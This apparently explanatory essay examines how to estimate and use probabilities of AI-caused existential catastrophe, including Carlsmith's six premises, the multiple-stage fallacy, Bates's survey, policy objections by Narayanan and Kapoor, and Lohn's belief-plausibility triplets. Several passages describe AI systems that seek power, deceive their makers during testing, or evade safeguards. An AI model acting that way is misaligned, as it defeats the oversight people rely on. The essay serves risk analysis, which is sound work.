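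The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw has some basis. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics papers may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues admit, however, that people have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed, so the one in a million is an illustration rather than an estimate of the collider's risk.

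### Castle Bravo and other mistakes

An argument can fail because of a slip in the calculation, a model that leaves something out, or a mistaken theory. American weapons designers made a modelling error in Castle Bravo, a nuclear test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

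Lord Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate failed because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about at the time. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than 100 times his upper limit.

The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, also had a flaw. One worry was that collisions might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

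Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed, five years after the collider started running, that the case for its safety relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, observers would exist only on planets that had been lucky, so they would see the same evidence. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year. Since a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion, we shouldn't assume that disaster is likely whenever one fails.

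The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. First, any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once. Second, black holes that didn't evaporate would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge, which known physics seems to rule out. Third, if such black holes could shed their charge, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones, which would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the three arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the chance is higher than that.

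Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it settled the matter. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Since the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a number that low.

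Extra uncertainty is more likely to raise an estimate that is almost zero than to lower it, because practically any alternative is higher. For the same reason, it lowers an estimate close to 100%, and it hardly affects one in the middle. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw might turn 0.001% into 0.002%, but it would turn 10% into something like 10.001%.

Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The authors reply that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This reply is less useful for AI, because people have proposed ways that either building it or going without it could cause disaster.

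### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to calculate the risk from AI in this way, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), starts from premises that Carlsmith considers far from certain. It is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Such systems need not be superintelligent. Carlsmith estimates the probability that they will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that drastically and permanently reduces the potential value of humanity's future.

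The table shows Carlsmith's six premises and the probability he gave each one, assuming the premises above it are true. The next two columns move every number by ten percentage points, with a cap of 98%. The last column contains Soares's off-the-cuff answers from *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares thinks Carlsmith's total is much too low.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points less | Ten points more | Soares |
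|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% | 95% |
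| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.4%** | **69%** |

Carlsmith explains most of these numbers. On the third premise, he expects that developers won't directly control or understand the objectives of systems they train, which makes full safety hard to achieve. But he also expects testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system deceives its makers, which he considers a fairly specific kind of behaviour. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than the permanent defeat of humanity.

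Ten points is a small error for numbers like these, yet the total in the high column is almost eight times the total in the low one. Multiplication compounds the changes, and changes to the lowest numbers matter most. Raising a 40% to 50%, for example, increases the product by a quarter. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but someone who is too optimistic about one premise may well be too optimistic about the others. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

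In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the increase, because even certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or about catastrophes that the six premises don't cover. In his replies to Soares, he said he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to lose control altogether. Doubling that premise's probability to 80% would by itself bring the total to 10.3%.

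### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Soares also objects to the method, arguing that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around 50%. Six steps then produce a total of about 1.6%, while three produce about 12.5%. On this view, Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflects the number of steps he chose.

Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

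Multiplying the steps is correct as long as each probability takes full account of the earlier steps having happened. People find this hard. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust, and that each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance in a fragile world and a 10% chance in a robust one. Before anything happens, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably fragile, so the second step now has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, nearly three times the naive answer.

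People disagree about whether AI risk has a hidden factor like this. Carlsmith suggests a few candidates, such as very rapid progress or general incompetence in governments and companies. But he sees little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful AI arrives. He also thinks some claims do require several separate things to happen, such as a forecast that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

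Yudkowsky also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and to know whether it had been useful, before calling it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said that its top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time.

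Carlsmith tried to check for the bias by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is only weak evidence against the bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason, but would add only a percentage point or two. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates each, and can make almost anything look likely. If ten separate routes each have a true chance of 3%, and a forecaster gives each 10%, the total comes to 100% instead of 30%.

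Soares recommends breaking survival into steps as well as catastrophe. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, a forecaster might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that humanity could survive without meeting all three conditions. His reply is convincing, but the example still shows that an estimate depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps.

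The bias probably did lower Carlsmith's original figure somewhat, but it explains little of the gap between him and Soares. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's numbers for just the third and fifth premises, his total would fall from 69% to 13%. On the fifth, Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so people are unlikely to get a useful warning. He also expects them to waste any warning they do get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith finds the pandemic example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reaction to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Counting the steps differently would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how AI and governments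 would behave.

### Bates and the skewed average

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Bates, criticizes the calculation for the opposite reason, arguing that people overestimate the risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probabilities of steps modelled on Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI gets invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

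Bates then created thousands of artificial respondents by drawing each of the six answers from a randomly chosen person, and multiplied each set of answers together. More than half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds was equivalent to a probability of 1.6%. The results are skewed because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer can't offset it, since even 100% leaves the product of the other answers unchanged. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that a single average hides this.

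But a low risk in most worlds is compatible with a high risk overall. Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% in nine of them and 60% in the tenth. The median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.6%, the same as Bates's figure. But the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, (9 × 1% + 60%)/10, or 6.9%. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the expected loss is $6.9 trillion, most of it from the tenth world, even though we probably don't live in that world. Someone who used the median would put the expected loss at $1 trillion.

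The ordinary mean of Bates's simulated results was just under 10%. Mixing different people's answers at random lowers that mean if pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every step, because it separates their high answers from one another. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the mean rose to about 17%. The simulated "worlds" are also only combinations of people's opinions, and the 42 volunteers from online forums may all be wrong in the same direction.

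Bates is right that the spread matters for decisions. In the ten-world example, a study that could tell which world we live in would be very valuable, because nine times out of ten it would show that expensive precautions were mostly unnecessary. Bates recommends spending much more on such research, and accepts that most measures against AI risk that were worth their cost before the analysis still are.

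### From one in 100 billion to near certainty

Individual estimates vary far more than Carlsmith's sensitivity test suggests. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Astronomers put the chance of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion per year, which over five years is 500 times the lowest survey answer. At the high end, Soares's three-step version of the argument gave a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and he thought even that was probably too low.

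Part of the reason is that a small probability has no obvious lower limit, so a guess can be wrong by a huge factor. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania at least knows that it is between ten thousand and a few billion. Trying to sound modest can also mislead people. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because a lower number would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high. An estimate of 5% for AI could be wrong in the same way, although we can't check it against a record of past cases, as geologists can with eruptions.

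People also copy one another's estimates. titotal describes how a well-known thinker's rough guess can become the "moderate" position that everyone else stays close to. Carlsmith's report could have had this effect on Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records. Most members had at least read it before estimating AI risk, and the group discussed it section by section, so if their numbers resembled Carlsmith's, that would not be independent confirmation. Carlsmith worries about a similar influence on himself, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it.

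titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Carlsmith thinks a rough number is still better than a phrase like "significant risk", because it helps people find out where they disagree. Whether governments should rely on these numbers is a separate dispute.

The formula for model error changes the most confident estimates the most, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. An optimist's reasoning might give a 1 in 100 billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the estimate should be about 1 in 100,000, a million times higher. A pessimist whose reasoning makes catastrophe 99.9% certain might allow a 5% chance of a flaw, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if there is one. The pessimist's estimate should then fall to about 96%, which makes survival about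 40 times as likely as before. With the same allowance for a flaw, an estimate of 5% would rise only to 5.8%. Allowing for mistakes therefore does little to settle whether the risk is closer to 5% or to 77%. That depends on how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would stop a failure in time.

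## The dispute over using catastrophe probabilities in policy

Carlsmith thinks a rough probability of catastrophe is more useful than a vague phrase. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on such numbers. They object to the use of extinction forecasts in public policy, though not by academics or companies, because a government can force people to bear the resulting burdens.

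They write that a liberal democracy should not restrict what its citizens may do because of a disputed belief, if a reasonable person could refuse to accept it. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would hurt the companies and users who benefit from them. The government would owe those people an explanation, and a probability alone is not an explanation. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for their evidence.

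### Where a probability could come from

People most often justify a probability by generalizing from a reference class of past cases. For extinction by AI, they have tried animal extinctions, past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these cases whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it.

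Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but even if they are right, their estimate gives no information about the chance of losing control of it.

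The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The participants' written reasons contained a lot of speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident. A good track record can be a reason to trust a judgement that the forecaster can't explain, but a record of predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on.

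They add that a track record can't show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, and a cautious one, who also knows it but never answers below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

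This figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, as in a tournament, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. A test that consists only of rare events needs far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. A few hundred suitable questions could therefore reveal that a forecaster overestimates very rare events. It is harder to show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI.

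Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that self-selection makes the published estimates from both AI researchers and forecasters too high, since people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number from the high end of their range.

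Such an error matters most when a government multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the size of the harm. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which might seem to justify stopping AI development. A 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would still justify a large safety budget but perhaps not a complete stop. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

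### Doubts that apply to both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their essay that governments should reject policies that restrict AI development, and that such policies would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked whether uncertainty about the risk also undermines the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would increase it. The reader also asked whether policies should help if the risk is high, as well as if it is negligible. Both questions are fair, because forecasters who can't justify an estimate of 10% to a sceptic have the same problem justifying 0.01% to someone who is worried. The essay's preference for superforecasters over AI experts is also harder to defend now, since the experts did better on the tournament's AI questions.

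The essay partly answers this by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk. It may not even favour the sceptics. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes other people to harm because it believes the system is safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

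Another reader pointed out that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. A cheap law that halves a 1% risk could be justified, but a 20% risk is no reason to pass a law that wouldn't reduce it. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no obvious equivalent to that assumption, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. People who quote a probability of catastrophe should therefore say what they assume people will do about it, though few of them currently do.

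A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, defended explicit numbers as better than verbal descriptions of risk. People interpret phrases like "very unlikely" in widely different ways, and calling a risk "negligible" is itself a forecast. Stating numbers also makes it easier to see how people would respond to evidence. For example, a sceptic might put the risk of extinction at one in a million and a worried person might put it at 10%. If hackers then used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, would move to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2%.

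The sceptic's numbers in this example contradict one another. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies an overall risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's figure. The mistake supports the case for using numbers, because one line of arithmetic reveals it and nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

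Another example in the Metaculus defence is the war in Ukraine. The site's forecasters gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 that Russia would invade before 2023, and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Some news outlets were still saying that it would not happen. This doesn't show that the method works for extinction, because there have been many wars and the Ukraine question resolved within months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, and they also want more forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects.

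Some sceptics reject forecasts of superintelligence as well as forecasts of catastrophe. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called it "completely baseless" to say that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this standard nobody could forecast any invention. He compares her argument to a remark by the writer Nassim Taleb that anyone who can prophesy the wheel already knows how to build one. Yet forecasters who didn't know the proof could sensibly give a probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, just as a chess player can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing its moves.

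### Slow standards and responsible scepticism

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but is more sympathetic to their standards than most people who are equally worried. Cotra compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rumour is some evidence. Scientists likewise set aside arguments that might reasonably persuade an individual, so they reach the truth more slowly than a perfect reasoner would. In return, they establish facts that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand. Cotra expects that if governments relaxed these standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful rules for AI.

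Scientific consensus can take decades to form. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the Earth, roughly eighty years before scientists came close to agreeing. A consensus on AI that formed ten times as fast would still take eight years, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to make human researchers obsolete in 2027. Experiments already struggle to keep up with new AI tools. In a randomised trial by METR, tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down a little. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI.

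Cotra concludes that the usual standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed", but still defends them. Cotra thinks scientists might agree in time to support serious technical standards, because researchers can now study thousands of public examples of AI agents that lie, cheat and evade safeguards, and AI could speed up the research. The essay gives no probability of such agreement, although much of the case for keeping the slow standards depends on it.

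Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that a "responsible" sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do anything the human mind can. Such a sceptic can still reasonably doubt that AI will automate its own development within a few years, quickly become superintelligent, and transform the world soon afterwards. One reason is that this would be the largest and fastest transformation in history, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Williams broadly shares this scepticism and counts Narayanan among such sceptics.

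Williams knows of no decisive argument for scepticism about these forecasts. Sceptics therefore have to admit that the forecasts might be right, and Williams thinks this should weigh heavily on collective decisions. The best sceptical arguments also concern the speed and extent of AI progress, not its direction. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 instead of 2028 has less reason to support an emergency halt, but still has good reason to support research on controlling it.

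The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study of sceptics and concerned experts showed that people can agree about where AI's abilities are heading and still disagree about how dangerous those abilities will be.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that part of the disagreement comes from asking for a single probability. The brief, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that experts also report how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

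Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. An observer has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* is the degree of certainty that the evidence supports. Only one face definitely has a star, so the belief that a star will come up is 1/6. *Plausibility* is whatever the evidence has not ruled out. Two faces are definitely blank and the other four could have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who wants a probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

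All three answers follow from a triplet, [C, N, I]. For AI, C is certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is certainty that there won't be one, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C/(C + N).

For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Separating N from I matters because a lack of evidence for something is not evidence against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has an 80% belief in his guilt but no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right. The resulting triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

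A single probability doesn't show how much of an expert's uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. The median concerned participant in the eight-week study initially gave a 25% chance of catastrophe. According to Lohn, the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both produce that figure, since 0.25/1 and 0.001/0.004 are both 0.25. An expert with the first triplet knows everything relevant and is uncertain only because of chance, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

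The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to pay for research, because more study could completely change the second expert's mind but can't help the first.

The sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. Two people with these triplets would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn thinks it more likely that the groups' beliefs differed, given the arguments each found persuasive.

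The formula for probability leaves ignorance out, which amounts to assuming that what people don't know resembles what they do. That may be reasonable for a die with half its faces showing, but one could also split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, so that the probability is C + I/2. The answer for the die then rises from 33% to 42%. For [0.25, 0.75, 0] it stays at 25%, but for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it rises from 25% to 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%.

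When ignorance is high, the result therefore depends mostly on the choice of formula. Lohn's formula is also very sensitive to small changes in its inputs in that case. If N in the second triplet fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would double from 25% to 50%, and nobody can measure the evidence against a catastrophe that precisely.

### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine the views of experts who have separate evidence. Suppose one expert is 15% confident that there will be a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If everything else they know counts as evidence against it, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the numbers shows how far the experts agree:

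- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.03/(1 − 0.29), or 0.042. No ignorance remains, so the plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule instead treats the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

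The result changes again if some or all of the remaining 85% and 80% is ignorance. In the middle rows of the table, Lohn treats the experts as 30% reliable and counts the other 70% of each opinion as ignorance.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% represent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
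| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

The same two opinions can produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32% and a plausibility anywhere from 4% to 100%. An analyst who hears only "15%" and "20%" can't tell which row applies without asking the experts what they meant.

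Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because when there is no ignorance the rule matches Bayes' theorem with a starting probability of 50%. Compared with 50%, both experts have found evidence against catastrophe, and their combined evidence is stronger than either expert's alone. If both had started at 10%, they would have found evidence for catastrophe, and combining it would give about 28%. The rule therefore assumes a starting probability, which is what people disagree about when a catastrophe has no precedent.

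Dempster's rule also gives wrong answers when experts rely on the same evidence. If two people have seen all six faces of a die with a star on one face, both should give a 1/6 chance of rolling the star, but the rule combines their answers into 1/26. Lohn warns that both rules assume independence. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a weighted geometric mean of each number in the experts' triplets and rescales the results. It correctly gives 1/6 in the die example. Pooling probably suits AI experts better, since they read many of the same papers. For the two experts who are 30% reliable, pooling gives a belief of 0.052 and a plausibility of 0.75.

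Like the sets of probabilities that some people propose for Ellsberg's urn, a triplet can leave a decision unsettled. If a precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%, then with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the plausibility of 99.7% would justify it but the belief of 0.1% would not. Lohn suggests that "alarmingly large" plausibility numbers might lead to more aggressive policy. But in the same triplet, the plausibility of *no* catastrophe is 99.9%. Any danger that people know almost nothing about has a high plausibility, including the danger of a disaster that advanced AI would have prevented.

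Lohn concedes that the combination rules can give strange results, and that experts may be less accurate with triplets than with probabilities, which they have practised more. The aim is to communicate risk better, and asking the two extra questions probably does that even without the mathematics. An expert who has to describe the evidence on each side gives the public some of the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

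### Scenarios nobody has listed

Experts can describe the evidence only for catastrophes they have thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible disasters into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They propose a way to keep identifying disasters in the last group.

Their proposal is modelled on an exercise that the American government sets for insurers. The insurers receive a detailed scenario of a fictional terrorist attack and must estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. In one scenario, a car bomb made with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. For AI, one group would write equally specific scenarios, and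 a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each disaster might happen and how much it would cost. The organisers would publish the results and repeat the process with a new scenario.

Suppose a disaster that nobody has observed has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, for an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If analysts who don't write scenarios have only a 30% chance of thinking of it, their estimates will be too low by an average of $700 million a year. The total shortfall grows with the number of such disasters.

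Writing frightening stories could also make people overestimate the danger, so Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers separate from the underwriters. An underwriter who did not write the story can more easily conclude that it is very unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues add that a story about the end of the world should not automatically lead to the strictest regulation.

Their mathematics can't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, though, because it depends on the assumption that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. Nobody can test that assumption without real disasters to check against. If the underwriters all exaggerated the risk, a longer and more detailed list would not correct the error. The exercise seems more useful for finding weak points that a government could fix, such as a laboratory that doesn't check who uses its equipment, because a fix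 can be worth its cost across a wide range of probabilities.

Publishing the stories may also be risky, because terrorists or an AI system with harmful aims could learn from them. The AI system might then choose an attack that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for researchers to share and improve them.

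## Climate damages and the conditions under which uncertainty supports precaution

A government that shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about every estimate of AI risk still has to decide how careful to be. Many people think that the less we know about a danger, the more careful we should be. Climate economists have examined this argument closely because they advise governments on warming that could be mild or ruinous.

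In the simplest case, a wider range of uncertainty around the same average probability does not justify more precaution. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. One government knows that its probability is 10%. Another knows only that the probability is between 0 and 20%, and thinks every value in that range equally likely. Both face an expected loss of $10 billion, because the second government's range also averages 10%. If preventing the disaster costs $8 billion, both should pay, and if it costs $12 billion, neither should. Uncertainty matters here only if it changes the average, as when a possible flaw in the analysis raises an estimate that was close to zero.

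This holds only for a single event. Suppose two power stations share a design, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1%. If the stations' shared probability of failure is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, the chance that both fail rises to 1.3%, because a bad design would affect both. Human extinction can happen only once, so uncertainty about its probability does not add to the expected loss in this way.

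### Damage that grows faster than its cause

Economists often assume that the damage from warming is proportional to the square of the temperature rise, so that twice the warming does four times the damage. If x is the warming and k is a constant, the damage is kx², and

expected damage = k(mean² + variance).

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out the forecast is. If k is $1 trillion, a warming of exactly 3°C would cost $9 trillion. Equal chances of 1°C and 5°C have the same mean but a variance of 4, so the expected damage is $13 trillion. A policy that halved the warming whatever its level would save three-quarters of the damage. That is $6.75 trillion if the warming is certain to be 3°C, and $9.75 trillion on average if it could be 1°C or 5°C, so the uncertainty is a reason to spend more.

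Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive might add to the risk in the same way. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 divided by the number of years people have to prepare. Ten years of preparation gives a 10% chance. Equal chances of 2 and 18 years also average ten years, but the chance of catastrophe is then (50% + 5.6%)/2, or about 28%. The formula is invented, but uncertainty about the date adds to the risk whenever the first few years of preparation help more than later ones, and adds nothing if every year helps equally.

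Extinction, however, limits the size of the harm. If we count only people alive today, the worst outcome is that they all die, so the damage cannot keep accelerating.

### Waiting in order to learn

Uncertainty can also support caution when a mistake would be permanent and people could learn more before they act. Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Launching it now brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Launching it later brings a gain of only 8 if it is safe.

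| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, go ahead only if safe | 0.95 × 8 | 7.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, go ahead anyway | 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100 | 2.6 |
| Never go ahead | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice if it reveals the truth, but it is worse than launching immediately if it reveals nothing and the launch happens anyway.

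The advantage of waiting disappears if people can undo the mistake. If someone could shut the technology down in time to limit the loss from a dangerous launch to 10, going ahead now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 9. Launching would then be the best way to learn whether the technology is dangerous.

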